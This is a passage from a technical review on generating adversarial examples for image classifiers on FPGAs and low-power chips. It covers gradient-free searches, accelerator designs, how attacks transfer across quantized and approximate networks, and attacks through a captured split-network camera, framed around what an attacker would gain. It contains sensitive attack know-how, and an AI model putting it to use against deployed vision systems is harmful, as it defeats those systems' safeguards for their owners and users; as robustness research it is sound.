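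### Searches that never estimate a gradient

The one-pixel attack, described in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017), changes only one pixel but can give it any colour. Each candidate change is five numbers, two for the position and three for the colour. The search uses differential evolution, starting with 400 random candidates. In each generation, it combines existing candidates to produce 400 new ones, tests each on the network, and keeps the new one if it does better than the candidate it would replace. With at most 100 generations, one search takes up to 40,400 forward passes.

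Success depended heavily on the images. Changing one pixel fooled three networks on 64% to 73% of CIFAR-10 pictures from a Kaggle competition, which the organisers had altered by blurring, cropping and adding a few bad pixels. On the original CIFAR-10 pictures, under more limited conditions, the attack succeeded on 23% to 35%. On larger ImageNet photographs, it fooled AlexNet 16% of the time. The 64% to 73% figures required more than one search per image, because Su and colleagues tried to reach each of the nine wrong labels in turn and counted the image if any attempt succeeded.

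The method doesn't need a useful gradient, which could matter for FINN's one-bit networks. In these networks, a tiny change in the input usually changes nothing and occasionally flips a unit, so the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can still compare candidates by their final scores.

Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), needs far fewer passes. It first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly raising or lowering each stripe's colour values by the full budget, ε. It then picks a square at a random position and sets each colour channel inside it to its original values plus or minus ε. The attack keeps the change if the network's loss moves in the attacker's favour and undoes it otherwise, then tries another square. Each trial takes one forward pass. On a 224 by 224 image, the first squares are about 50 pixels wide, and they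 shrink as the search goes on.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 0.05, about 13 brightness levels out of 255. It fooled ResNet-50 on every image the network had classified correctly, after an average of 73 passes and a median of 11. Against Inception-v3, it needed 197 passes on average and failed on 0.3% of images. For VGG-16, another common classifier, the median was 1, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the images.

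These numbers make a forward-only chip look much better as an attack device. The 73 forward passes take about as many operations as 36 PGD steps. At the 11 milliseconds per image that Omidsajedi and colleagues measured for ResNet-50 on one FPGA core, they would take roughly 0.8 seconds. This estimate combines two separate experiments. The FPGA ran a quantized network, while Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an ordinary pretrained one on standard hardware, so the number of passes could differ. The figures are for causing any wrong answer, and causing a particular one would probably take longer.

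The shape of the changes explains much of the efficiency. A convolutional network applies small filters to the image, often three by three pixels, and a filter responds most strongly when the change covers its whole window. For a given number of pixels, a square contains more complete windows than any other shape. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the changed pixels at random and chose each sign separately, the attack on ResNet-50 took 401 passes on average. Gathering the pixels into squares cut this to 153, and also giving each colour channel a single sign within the square cut it to 73.

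Square Attack sometimes beats PGD even when the attacker can compute gradients, because some defences make a model's gradient misleading without removing the adversarial examples. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked one such model, a digit recogniser trained with a method called Clean Logit Pairing. A single run of PGD reduced its accuracy to 62.4%, while a single run of Square Attack, with up to 20,000 passes per image, reduced it to 6.1%. With 10,000 restarts from random points, PGD reduced it to 4.1%.

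### What an FPGA can do at the same time

Within a layer, nearly all the multiplications are independent, so an FPGA can do as many at once as it has multipliers. The signed step and the projection are even easier to run in parallel, because each colour value needs only an addition and a couple of comparisons, which lookup tables can handle. But the layers have to run in order. In a PGD step, the backward pass can't start until the forward pass has produced a loss, and the next step can't start until the image has been updated.

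This matters most for a pipelined circuit, in which each stage holds a different image. If a circuit has ten stages that take one millisecond each, an image takes 10 milliseconds to go through, but a new one can enter every millisecond. If 400 images are ready at the start, the last comes out after 409 milliseconds. If each image depends on the result of the one before, the job takes 4 seconds, and nine tenths of the circuit is idle at any moment.

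Finite differences suit such a circuit well because the attacker can list all 6,144 altered images in advance and feed them in without waiting for an answer. In ZOO, the 256 passes of each round are also independent, and Chen and colleagues batched them to keep a GPU busy. Differential evolution has 400 independent passes per generation, but it must compare their scores before it can produce the next 400.

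Square Attack is harder to run in parallel, since each trial starts from the image that the last successful trial produced. An attacker could test ten different squares at once and keep the best. Early in the search this wastes work, because several of the squares might have helped if tried one after another. It wastes much less later, when most squares probably fail, because a failed trial leaves the image unchanged and the other squares are still valid tests of it.

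PGD has the same problem with a single image, and the simplest remedy is to attack many images at once. An attacker who cares about only one image can run several attacks on it from different random starting points. On ordinary networks, the extra runs may achieve little. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses were very similar, with no outliers. In their experiments, the loss also stopped rising after a small number of steps. A faster chip would have finished those runs sooner without finding a much better perturbation for the model they attacked. An attacker has a good reason to use restarts against a model like the one trained with Clean Logit Pairing.

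## Hardware designs and what they measured

Searches of research papers and the web for hardware that generates adversarial examples, with terms such as FGSM, PGD, "input gradient" and on-device generation, found only A3, the accelerator by Guo and colleagues. A3 exists only in simulation and is not an FPGA. The searches found no measurements of an FPGA or any other low-power chip generating adversarial examples. Somebody may well have built such a device, since the searches were limited and attackers have little reason to publish.

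The evidence about FPGAs has to come from related work. Engineers have used FPGAs to run networks hardened against attack, to train networks, and to calculate gradients that help explain a network's predictions. A device that generates attacks would need parts of the circuits used for all three tasks.

### A3, an accelerator for physical attacks

Guo and colleagues presented A3 at a 2019 conference on sustainable computing. They wanted to produce perturbations faster so that engineers could train better-defended networks. Their main example is RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations), an algorithm that computes changes someone could apply to a real object, such as a road sign. Like PGD, RP2 repeats a forward pass and a backward pass many times, but it keeps the perturbation small by adding its size to the loss, whereas PGD projects the image back inside a fixed budget.

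A3 multiplies using memristors, electrical components that keep whatever resistance they were last set to. They are arranged in crossbars, grids of 128 rows and 128 columns of wires with a memristor at every crossing. The chip applies a voltage to each row. The current through each memristor equals that voltage times the memristor's conductance (the inverse of its resistance), and the currents in each column add up. For example, if two memristors in a column have conductances of 2 and 3, and their rows carry voltages of 1 and 0.5, their total current is 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5. The chip computes this weighted sum without moving the weights out of memory. Each memristor holds four bits, so each weight takes up two neighbouring memristors.

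Guo and colleagues compared A3 with PipeLayer, a memristor accelerator for training networks that Song and colleagues published in 2017. They built their own model of PipeLayer from its published description. Because an attack leaves the weights fixed, it needs much less memory than training, so A3 has a main buffer of 2 megabytes where PipeLayer has 32. Guo and colleagues spent the saving on extra crossbars. One version of A3 has the same power as PipeLayer, and another has the same chip area:

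| Design | Main buffer | Crossbars | Power | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PipeLayer, as modelled | 32 MB | 16,128 | 49.7 W | 36.8 mm² |
| A3, equal power | 2 MB | 17,265 | 49.7 W | 24.0 mm² |
| A3, equal area | 2 MB | 27,553 | 78.5 W | 36.8 mm² |

The equal-power version has only 7% more crossbars, because shrinking the buffer saves only about 3 watts out of nearly 50. Most of the power goes to the converters that turn the analogue currents back into digital numbers. They use 32 watts in PipeLayer, and every new crossbar needs its own. The buffer took up 16.4 of PipeLayer's 36.8 square millimetres, so the equal-area version has 71% more crossbars, but it draws 58% more power.

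### Storing a weight in one crossbar

Conductances can't be negative, so to allow negative weights, PipeLayer stores each weight as the difference between conductances in two crossbars. A weight of −3, for example, might be stored as a conductance of 1 in the "positive" crossbar and 4 in the "negative" one. This doubles the number of memristors needed.

A3's second improvement compares every conductance with a shared constant. If the constant is 8, a conductance of 5 represents −3 and 11 represents +3. One extra column of circuits supplies the constant for a whole crossbar, so the same number of crossbars can hold nearly twice as many weights.

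The extra room matters because a chip that can't hold all the weights has to overwrite some of them during the attack. Guo and colleagues give an example with three images and a four-layer network, on a chip with space for only two layers. The first image passes through the first two layers in two cycles, then waits for the other two images to do the same before the chip loads the weights of the third and fourth layers. During the backward pass, the chip has to reload the weights of the first two layers. It updates the perturbation in the 16th cycle. A chip with space for all four layers would avoid the reloading and the waiting.

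### What the A3 simulations found

Guo and colleagues tested eight networks in their own simulator. Four came from earlier work, including road-sign classifiers, a digit recogniser and Inception-v3, and the other four were modified versions of these. The paper gives the speedups only as bar charts and general descriptions. At equal power, the smaller buffer alone made the attack slightly faster, while single-crossbar storage helped much more. The equal-area version was faster than the equal-power version on every network. One of the digit recognisers never needed any weights overwritten, even on PipeLayer.

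The efficiency results are less clear. *Fooling AI with AI*, a one-page summary of the same project by Guo, Peng and colleagues, puts the equal-area version's average power efficiency at nearly twice PipeLayer's. The full paper claims only that the average is better, and reports that some networks did slightly worse than on PipeLayer. The full paper's claim is safer. The equal-area version has only about 8% more crossbars per watt than PipeLayer, so a doubling would have to come mainly from less overwriting.

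No one has measured these results on a chip. The power and area figures come from modelling tools and earlier publications. Guo and colleagues do not compare A3 with a GPU, which most attackers would otherwise use. They also give no success rates for the perturbations, though they say that A3's limited precision did not affect the attack.

A3 would also make a poor portable device, because even the equal-power version draws about five times the 9.97 watts that Omidsajedi and colleagues measured for one DPU core on the ZCU102 board. But the memory saving might carry over to an FPGA. The ZCU102 has about 4 megabytes of block RAM, so a 32-megabyte buffer would have to go in a separate memory chip. A 2-megabyte buffer could stay on the FPGA and leave about half the block RAM free for weights.

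### A road-sign defence on a small FPGA

Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *FPGA Adaptive Neural Network Quantization for Adversarial Image Attack Defense*, built a system that recognises German road signs and resists adversarial examples. They used adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. This raised the network's average accuracy under white-box attacks from 66% to 81%. They trained the network on an RTX4000 graphics card and then loaded the finished weights onto the FPGA, which only ran the network forwards and did not generate adversarial examples.

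The design runs on a Zynq ZU3EG, a chip that combines an FPGA with ordinary processor cores. It uses all 360 of the chip's DSP blocks, a seventh as many as the ZCU102 has. The network has five convolutional blocks and a final layer that chooses the sign. Its weights have 4 bits and its intermediate values only 2, so both fit in the FPGA's own memory. Each layer has its own circuit, which starts as soon as the previous one begins to produce output.

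Lu and colleagues timed the FPGA on 2,100 images. By their throughput figure, it processed about 288 images per second, and it drew about 2.8 watts, or 0.01 joules per image. The RTX4000 graphics card was about a quarter faster but drew more than 35 watts. They calculated that the FPGA did 20.03 billion operations per joule, about 11 times the graphics card's 1.83 billion.

The comparison with an Intel i9 processor is less reliable. Lu and colleagues report that the FPGA had 3.15 times the processor's throughput, but also that it classified 152 more images per second, which would make it only about 2.1 times as fast.

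This is good evidence that a very small FPGA can run forward passes with little energy, but not that this circuit would make a good attack device. The photographs are 160 by 160 pixels in three colours, so estimating a full input gradient with central differences would take 153,600 forward passes. The passes are independent, so the pipeline would stay full, and at 288 passes per second the estimate would take about nine minutes and 1,500 joules. But a 2-bit intermediate value has only four possible levels, so many changes to a single pixel would disappear in the rounding, and the estimated gradient could be mostly zeros.

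Square Attack changes many pixels at once, so more of its changes should survive. However, its trials depend on each other and would run at well below 288 per second. Switching surrogates would also be slow, because the weights are part of the FPGA's configuration file. Lu and colleagues had to generate a new file to load the adversarially trained version of the same network.

Other work on FPGAs and adversarial examples is also defensive. *HASI* (2021), for example, describes a method for detecting adversarial inputs and tests it on a larger network accelerator, again on a Zynq chip.

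### FPGAs that train networks

A training accelerator is closer to an attack device because it contains a backward pass. *Reconfigurable Logic Based Acceleration of Convolutional Neural Network Training* (Flengas, 2024) describes one designed for the ZCU102. It has separate circuits for the forward and backward passes of convolutional, pooling and fully connected layers, and another for updating the weights. The design splits the work between the FPGA and the board's processor and handles several images in parallel.

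Flengas reports these speeds and energy costs for training:

- The FPGA processed 374 images per second at 4.16 watts, or 0.011 joules per image.
- An Intel i7 laptop processor managed 259 images per second and used 16.55 times as much energy per image.
- An RTX 3060 laptop GPU managed 1,333 images per second and used 7.75 times as much energy per image.

The FPGA's power figure seems to have been estimated for the finished design rather than measured, so the energy ratios are less certain than the speeds. The thesis covers small networks such as LeNet-4, an early digit recogniser, so its 374 images per second is weak evidence of how fast the same board could train ResNet-50.

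An attacker could adapt this design by removing the circuit that updates the weights, then adding a backward pass through the first layer to the pixels and a circuit for the signed step and projection. Flengas didn't do this, but the training speed allows a rough estimate of the attack speed. If one PGD step took as long as one training step, which is plausible for a small network, the FPGA could run 374 steps per second. At 20 steps per image, it would produce about 19 images per second and use 0.22 joules per image. The GPU would produce about 67 images per second on the same assumption. These rates assume a steady supply of images to process in parallel, so an attacker with only one image would probably get a much lower rate.

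*EcoFlow* (2022) runs the backward pass on fixed low-power accelerators, built as grids of small processing elements, by giving the grid a schedule for that pass. To calculate weight gradients, for instance, the chip sends each error to all the elements at once and each input value only to the elements that need it. The elements multiply the two and keep running totals. According to *EcoFlow*, the existing connections in such grids also suit calculating a layer's input gradients. This suggests that the obstacle to running the backward pass on some inference-only chips is the control of data movement more than a lack of arithmetic hardware, though an attacker who had captured a device would still need a way to change that control.

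### Gradients that explain predictions

Feature attribution tries to show which parts of an input led a network to its answer. For a photograph, the result is usually a heatmap in which the brightest areas mattered most. A simple method calculates the gradient ∇ₓs, which is how the score s of the chosen class changes as each pixel changes. An attacker can use the same gradient in an FGSM step to lower that score, so a chip that explains a prediction this way has already done most of the computation needed for an attack.

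In *Gradient Backpropagation based Feature Attribution to Enable Explainable-AI on the Edge*, Bhat, Assoa and Raychowdhury (2022) designed an FPGA accelerator that sends gradients back through the network and supports three attribution methods. They built it to produce heatmaps, but of the circuits described here, it is probably the closest to an attack generator on an edge FPGA. An attacker would have to check which method the circuit was using, because some attribution methods deliberately alter the backward pass to make a cleaner picture. Their output isn't the true gradient, so its signs might be wrong for an attack.

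A later result is less relevant, though it looks more impressive. Bhat and Raychowdhury ran Grad-CAM, a method for explaining a classifier's predictions, on an FPGA with a small version of ResNet-18. With standard software on CPUs and GPUs, producing the explanation added an overhead of more than 200% to an ordinary prediction. They attributed this to the software deriving the gradient calculation again at run time. They derived the formulas in advance and gave the FPGA a fixed schedule, which cut the overhead to less than 1%.

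Computing the gradient for an attack takes more work than computing it for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM normally propagates the gradient back only to the last convolutional layer, because it needs a coarse map of important regions. An attack has to propagate it through all the earlier layers to the pixels, which takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. A fixed schedule could remove the software overhead from an attack too, but not that arithmetic.

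### Turning a gradient program into a circuit

Designing a backward pass by hand takes time and skill. *INR-Arch* (Abi-Karam, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) automated much of the job. Its compiler extracts the list of operations from a gradient calculation written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, and removes duplicates. In one example, this reduced the list from 5,531 entries to 396. The compiler then generates an FPGA design in which the operations pass numbers to each other through short queues.

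Short queues save memory, but they can halt the circuit permanently. Suppose the same numbers go to a matrix multiplication and a cosine, and a third operation multiplies the two results together. The matrix multiplication must read all its inputs before it produces anything, while the cosine starts producing results immediately. The cosine's output queue fills up while the multiplier waits for the matrix multiplication. The cosine then stops accepting inputs, which blocks the source, so the matrix multiplication never receives the rest of its numbers. The compiler looks for paths that split and rejoin like this and lengthens the queues where necessary. The same problem could easily arise in an attack circuit, because the backward pass has to combine returning errors with records from the forward pass.

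Abi-Karam and colleagues tested the compiler on an unusual kind of network that stores a single picture. It takes a position in the picture and returns the colour there, and its gradient gives how quickly the colour changes with position. This is a true input gradient, but the input has only two numbers, and the network is tiny compared with an image classifier. The target was an Alveo U50, an FPGA card for data centres. For 64 positions at a time, a cycle-by-cycle simulation of the circuit gave an FPGA time of 1.83 milliseconds. On real hardware, an RTX A6000 graphics card took 2.80 milliseconds and an Intel Xeon processor took 3.34.

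The reported energy figures are energy multiplied by time, which counts the FPGA's speed twice. Dividing by the time gives about 0.055 joules for the FPGA, 0.051 for the CPU and 0.20 for the GPU, so the FPGA used less energy than the GPU but slightly more than the CPU. The FPGA was the fastest of the three for this calculation, but it drew about 30 watts on average, which is not low power.

In a second experiment, Abi-Karam and colleagues built a circuit for the second-order gradient (the gradient of the gradient), which takes far more operations than the first-order one. With the same amount of parallelism in each matrix multiplication, the second-order circuit took 2.54 milliseconds and the first-order circuit took 2.55. The extra operations added no time because they ran alongside the others, but they raised the number of DSP blocks from 1,039 to 3,889. A backward pass for an attack might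 likewise add little time if the chip had enough free DSP blocks, but the ZU3EG in the road-sign system had none left. To handle an ordinary image classifier, the compiler would also need more operations in its library, which covers only those that the picture-storing networks use.

### Predicting the gradient

An attacker might avoid building a backward pass. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) proposes estimating the input gradient from a hidden layer's values, which the network already calculates during the forward pass. The method fits a linear formula that maps those values to the gradient, then uses the estimate in an FGSM-like step. It is meant to produce more adversarial examples in a given time, not to run attacks on small chips.

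It could still suit an inference-only accelerator that lets the owner read a hidden layer. The attacker would fit the formula on a machine that can calculate true gradients, then load it onto the accelerator as one more layer. That layer could be too large. With 512 hidden values and a 224 by 224 colour image, a plain linear formula has about 77 million weights, or 77 megabytes at one byte each. For a 32 by 32 image it would take only 1.6 megabytes, which would fit in the ZCU102's block RAM if the surrogate left enough room.

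## Whether attacks made at low precision fool other models

An attack device usually runs a surrogate model with rounded numbers, and some low-power designs also use approximate multipliers that get certain products wrong. The target may be a full-precision model in a data centre, an 8-bit model on a camera or a different network. Rounding can interfere with the device's search for a perturbation, and a perturbation that fools the surrogate can fail on a target that rounds differently.

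### What rounding removes from a gradient

If the device stores the input gradient as 8-bit integers, scaled so that the largest entry becomes 127, any entry smaller than half a unit, or about 0.4% of the largest, rounds to zero and loses its sign. For example, if the largest entry is 0.9, an entry of 0.003 scales to 0.42 and rounds to 0. FGSM at full precision would change that colour value by the whole perturbation budget, but with the rounded gradient it doesn't change the value at all.

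The damage from rounding depends on how uneven the gradient is. If the entries for a 224 by 224 colour image followed a bell curve, 8-bit rounding would erase about 1.4% of them. Four-bit rounding would erase about a quarter, but the attacker would lose only about 5% of the expected rise in loss because the erased entries are the smallest. A single outlier 20 times larger than the next largest entry would stretch the scale so much that even 8-bit rounding would erase over a quarter of the others. These figures are calculations for an idealised gradient, not measurements. Rounding inside the network may matter more, because an error that becomes zero in a late layer can't contribute to the gradient at the pixels. A designer can reduce this risk by choosing a separate scale for each layer.

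Rounding can also erase small steps. If the device stores the image in whole brightness levels, a step of 0.4 takes a value from 120 to 120.4, which rounds back to 120. Twenty such steps should add up to 8 levels, but the value stays at 120. The attacker can avoid this by keeping the running perturbation in 16-bit numbers and rounding only the copy that goes into the surrogate. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the 16-bit perturbation takes about 300 kilobytes, which would fit in the ZCU102's block RAM.

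### A zero gradient does not make a model safe

When a network rounds its intermediate values, as FINN's one-bit networks do, its output changes in steps as the input changes, so its exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026), a study of models on very small devices, identifies this zero gradient as the barrier to white-box attacks on quantized networks.

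A zero gradient makes one way of searching for adversarial examples fail, but the examples may still exist. It therefore doesn't support Della Torca's conclusion that networks with 8-bit approximate multipliers are not vulnerable to gradient-based attacks. In the same thesis, examples produced by gradient-based attacks on full-precision networks also fooled the approximate versions. An adapted one-pixel attack, which needs no gradient, fooled the approximate networks directly on 27% to 76% of images.

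Researchers call this problem gradient masking. Huckelberry and colleagues reproduce a clear case from earlier tests by Costa and Pinto. ZOO, which estimates the gradient from tiny changes to the input, reduced a full-precision CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 88.3% to 24.7%, but the 8-bit version's accuracy stayed at 87.5%. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the final label, reduced the same 8-bit network's accuracy to 6.5%. The 8-bit network was about as easy to fool as the full-precision one, and rounding had probably erased ZOO's tiny changes.

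### Straight-through estimates

An attacker who controls the surrogate can get a usable direction by ignoring the rounding during the backward pass. Shrestha and Großmann (2024), in *Properties that allow or prohibit transferability of adversarial attacks among quantized networks*, used this method, called a straight-through estimate. In the forward pass, their networks round a value r between 0 and 1 to n bits:

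q = round((2ⁿ − 1) · r) / (2ⁿ − 1)

In the backward pass, they set ∂L/∂r equal to ∂L/∂q, as if q and r were the same number.

With 2 bits, q can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. An r of 0.4 is multiplied by 3 to give 1.2, rounded to 1, then divided by 3 to give a q of 1/3. If the loss is three times q, the loss is 1 and its true slope at this point is zero. The straight-through estimate of the slope is 3, so the attacker knows to raise r. Raising r to 0.45 changes nothing, since it still rounds to 1/3, but at 0.55 it rounds to 2/3 and the loss jumps to 2.

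The estimate can be wrong, especially with few bits, because it ignores how far a value is from the next rounding step. But it suits custom hardware because the backward circuit can pass errors straight through each rounding stage. Shrestha and Großmann rounded the weights and intermediate values but kept the gradients at full precision, so their results don't include the damage an 8-bit backward pass would do.

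### Moving an attack between bit-widths

Shrestha and Großmann trained ResNet20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and an eight-layer network on MNIST digits, each at full precision and at 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 bits. They used each version as both the source and the target of attacks, so the tests cover transfer from low precision to high and the reverse. For each pair of networks, they attacked 1,000 images that both had classified correctly, and repeated this three times.

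The paper tests five attacks: FGSM, the Boundary Attack, Carlini and Wagner's attack, universal perturbations built from FGSM steps, and JSMA, which changes the few pixels that most affect the answer. It shows the individual transfer rates only as heat maps, but concludes that transfer was poor overall. The Boundary Attack and Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled the source network on almost every image, yet most of the resulting examples failed against networks at other bit-widths.

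Part of the explanation is what Shrestha and Großmann call quantization shift. Rounding can make two slightly different weights equal in the surrogate, and an attack that relies on this may fail on a full-precision target, where they still differ. Input gradients also point in different directions at different bit-widths. Shrestha and Großmann suggest that the Boundary Attack also transfers poorly because it starts from a random image that the network already misclassifies and moves towards the original, so its steps point the wrong way for transfer. A simpler possible explanation is that both this attack and Carlini and Wagner's try to make the perturbation as small as possible. The result may therefore lie just beyond the source's decision boundary, where a slightly different boundary is enough to make the attack fail.

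If so, a larger perturbation should transfer better. Shrestha and Großmann found that it did when they set Carlini and Wagner's attack to produce more confident wrong answers, although past a certain point most of the images became unrecognisable. Their universal perturbations also transferred better than single FGSM steps, but on CIFAR-10 the universal perturbations were allowed to be twice as large (0.1 against 0.05), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

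The universal perturbations transferred best on average when the source was the 1-bit ResNet20, and worst when it was the full-precision version. The same pattern appeared when the targets were a larger ResNet or an 11-layer network of a different design. This suggests that an attacker with a small FPGA could use FINN-style one-bit networks as surrogates, at least for universal perturbations on small images. In these tests, the sources that did best against other bit-width versions generally did best against other architectures too, so the attacker could also compare surrogates by testing their examples on other bit-width versions, without querying the target.

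However, finding an adversarial example on a quantized network may take a larger perturbation. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024), a follow-up to Shrestha and Großmann's study, tested attacks on the same network used to generate them. Some attacks still succeeded at a high rate, but quantized networks generally required more distortion. An attacker with a strict limit on perturbation size might therefore find fewer examples to transfer.

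How often attacks transfer depends on more than bit-width. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial examples still transfer between quantized and ordinary networks, but that the transfer rate is highly sensitive to integer precision, the number of bits before the binary point, which sets the largest value the network can store.

### From approximate hardware to other models

An approximate multiplier leaves out some of the usual circuitry, which saves power but makes some products wrong. One 8-bit design in the library that Della Torca used draws about a third less power than an exact multiplier, with an average relative error of 9%. Della Torca and Valentina Casola tested whether adversarial examples made on networks with such multipliers fool other models. Transfer in this direction matters most for an attack device built from low-power arithmetic.

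They used three CIFAR-10 classifiers: a small custom network called MinNet, ResNet8 and ResNet24. Each had a full-precision version, an 8-bit quantized version and two approximate versions. The approximate multipliers existed only as lookup tables in software on a graphics card. Casola and Della Torca attacked the approximate networks with an extended one-pixel attack that starts with one pixel and adds more, up to 50, until the answer changes. It succeeded on 90% to 98% of the images. They then tried the successful examples on the other networks, with these transfer rates:

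| Approximate source | Full precision, same architecture | Quantized, same architecture | Other approximate version | Other architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinNet | 39–46% | 55–71% | 58–68% | 12–21% |
| ResNet8 | 33–39% | 58–71% | 51–66% | 22–41% |
| ResNet24 | 34–35% | 66–79% | 66–72% | 29–43% |

The attacks were much less effective against a full-precision model, even when the architecture stayed the same. Examples made on the approximate ResNet24 fooled the full-precision ResNet24 less often than they fooled MinNet, a much smaller network with a quite different architecture. Examples made on MinNet transferred poorly to both ResNets, so a surrogate small enough to fit on the chip may be too simple to stand in for a large target.

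The high rates in the middle columns are probably due as much to shared weights as to shared precision. Casola and Della Torca made each approximate network by swapping the multipliers in the quantized one, which left its weights unchanged. Quantization had changed the weights because it involved training with the rounding in place. This would also help explain why Shrestha and Großmann, who quantized their networks during training, found no advantage in matching the target's architecture. An attacker who has captured a camera with the same weights as the target has a much better chance of fooling it than one who has trained a similar network.

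Della Torca also measured transfer in the opposite direction, from full-precision networks to the quantized and approximate versions. PGD examples from MinNet fooled those versions 34% to 36% of the time, and those from the two ResNets 12% to 16% of the time. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded 43% to 72% of the time. DeepFool, which steps towards the nearest decision boundary, succeeded 87% to 89% of the time. Its rates for MinNet and ResNet24 are identical to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

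A high transfer rate can be misleading because it counts only the examples that fooled the source model. Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled the full-precision ResNet24 on 14.4% of images, and 52.4% of those examples also fooled the quantized version, so the attack fooled both models on about 7.5% of images. PGD had a transfer rate of only 14.3%, but it fooled the source model on 99.4% of images and both models on 14.2%, nearly twice as many as Carlini and Wagner's attack. The attacks also used perturbations of different sizes, so none of these figures can be used to rank the methods fairly.

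### Full-precision surrogates against 8-bit targets

The attacker's surrogate doesn't have to match the target's precision if it learns from the target's predicted labels. Huckelberry and colleagues queried an 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifier with 50,000 images, recorded only the labels and trained full-precision surrogates on them. The surrogates agreed with the target on about 83% of images. The researchers then made adversarial examples from 1,000 test images, changing pixels by at most 8 brightness levels, and tested them on the 8-bit target and a full-precision version of the same network.

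PGD reduced the 8-bit model's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%, and the full-precision model's from 84.8% to 40.2%. FGSM reduced them to 50.0% and 51.1%. On a second task, deciding whether a photograph contains a person, the stronger attack lowered accuracy only from 86.1% to 73.4% for the 8-bit model and from 86.5% to 74.4% for the full-precision model. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that two-class problems are harder to attack because there is only one wrong answer.

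The new attack did almost the same damage at both precisions, so the results are poor evidence for their view that the weakness is specific to quantized hardware. ZOO and Square Attack, the methods it was compared with, did much worse against the 8-bit model. The comparison with Square Attack also favours the new method, because the version of Square Attack that limits the change to each value was allowed only about a third as much change.

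This suggests that someone with an inference-only accelerator could use a computer that can calculate gradients to train the surrogate and make the examples, though the accelerator would then have little to do. The tests also transferred examples from full-precision surrogates to 8-bit targets, so they don't show that examples made on an 8-bit surrogate would work equally well against a full-precision target. The attacker also needs to make 50,000 queries, which is possible on a captured device but might not be on a website.

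### Does approximate hardware defend the target?

In *Defensive Approximation* (2021), Guesmi and colleagues argued that approximate multipliers protect a model from adversarial attacks. Their multiplier replaces the small circuits that add three bits at a time with approximate ones. For 1 + 1 + 0, an exact circuit outputs a sum bit of 0 and a carry of 1, which together represent 2. The approximate circuit copies one input to the sum and another to the carry, so it outputs 1 and 1, which represent 3. The errors depend on the numbers being multiplied, and 96% of the products were too large in magnitude. In circuit simulation, the multiplier used about half the energy of a conventional one.

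Guesmi and colleagues made adversarial examples on exact networks and tried them on networks with the same weights but an approximate multiplier. Across eight attacks, the transfer rate was between 1% and 28% for LeNet-5, a digit recogniser, and between 12% and 38% for AlexNet on CIFAR-10. Transfer from the exact AlexNet to a 4-bit quantized network was much higher, at 60% for FGSM, 74% for PGD and 68% for Carlini and Wagner's attack, so 4-bit rounding alone gave much less protection than the approximate multiplier.

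They also attacked the approximate LeNet-5 directly and needed larger perturbations to fool it than to fool the exact network. This evidence is more limited. Each example took five to six days because the multiplier was emulated in software, so they used only two attacks and a few images.

Siddique and Hoque (2021), in *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?*, responded by testing eight approximate multipliers in LeNet-5. They too generated the adversarial examples on exact networks and then tested them on approximate ones. An attack that lowers an image's contrast reduced the exact network's accuracy by 0.06% and an approximate network's by 53%. PGD with a budget of 0.05 reduced the exact network's accuracy by one percentage point and an approximate network's by 23.

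These figures are for the worst multiplier. In the PGD test, the other seven approximate networks lost between two and five points. In the contrast test, they lost at most three. The worst network fell from 93% to 45% in that test, a loss of 48 points, and the claimed 53% seems to come from subtracting its 45% from the exact network's 98%. In a preliminary experiment, Siddique and Hoque found that two approximate networks resisted PGD better than their exact versions, as Guesmi and colleagues would have predicted.

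Siddique and Hoque are right that approximation isn't a universal defence, since one multiplier that fails to protect a model is a counterexample. But their results don't show that approximation usually makes a model easier to fool. One of the two papers used a multiplier for 32-bit numbers that makes large errors, the other used multipliers for 8-bit integers, and the effect seems to depend on the multiplier. Both papers also ran the target model on the approximate hardware. Goodfellow and colleagues found with their digit networks that transfer rates between two models can differ sharply depending on which one the examples were made on, so neither result shows how well examples made on approximate hardware would fool other models.

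Sixteen-bit arithmetic has much less effect. Guesmi and colleagues tested bfloat16, a shortened number format that keeps the range of 32-bit numbers, and saw no improvement in robustness. *Mind Your Boundaries* (2026) tests a defence against attacks that cross from one edge node to another. The attacks were made with FGSM, PGD and two other methods. At a middle setting, the defence stopped 58.34% of attacks on the original model and 55.30% on a 16-bit version. Both tests concern the precision of the model under attack, so they suggest only indirectly that an attacker could use 16-bit numbers on the attack device with little loss of effectiveness. Those numbers would take twice the memory of 8-bit ones.

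### When the edge device holds part of the model

Some systems split a network between two machines. A camera runs the first layers and sends their output to a server, which runs the rest. An attacker who captures such a camera gets an exact copy of those layers but can't calculate the final loss.

When a camera runs the first layers of a network and a server runs the rest, an attacker may be able to fool the server using only the camera's layers. Suppose those layers turn a photograph of a panda into the values 5 and 0, and a photograph of a gibbon into 1 and 4. The attacker can use the distance from 1 and 4 as the loss and alter the panda photograph to bring its values as close to them as possible. If the values matched exactly, the server would have to answer "gibbon", because it receives only these values. The backward pass only goes through the camera's layers, so this takes less computation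 than attacking the whole network.

This argument is based on how a split network works and doesn't show how often the attack succeeds. With a small perturbation budget, the attacker will usually get only part of the way to the gibbon's values, and can't tell whether that is enough without querying the server. The position of the split probably matters a lot. The earliest layers mostly respond to edges and colours, so two images that look different to a person will usually produce different values there. The attack is probably much easier if the camera runs most of the network.

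## When speed, energy and price matter to the attacker

An attacker choosing between an FPGA and a graphics card can compare what a successful attack costs on each. The calculation starts with the cost of making one adversarial example that fools the surrogate and divides it by the transfer rate:

cost per successful attack = (C + E + H) / T

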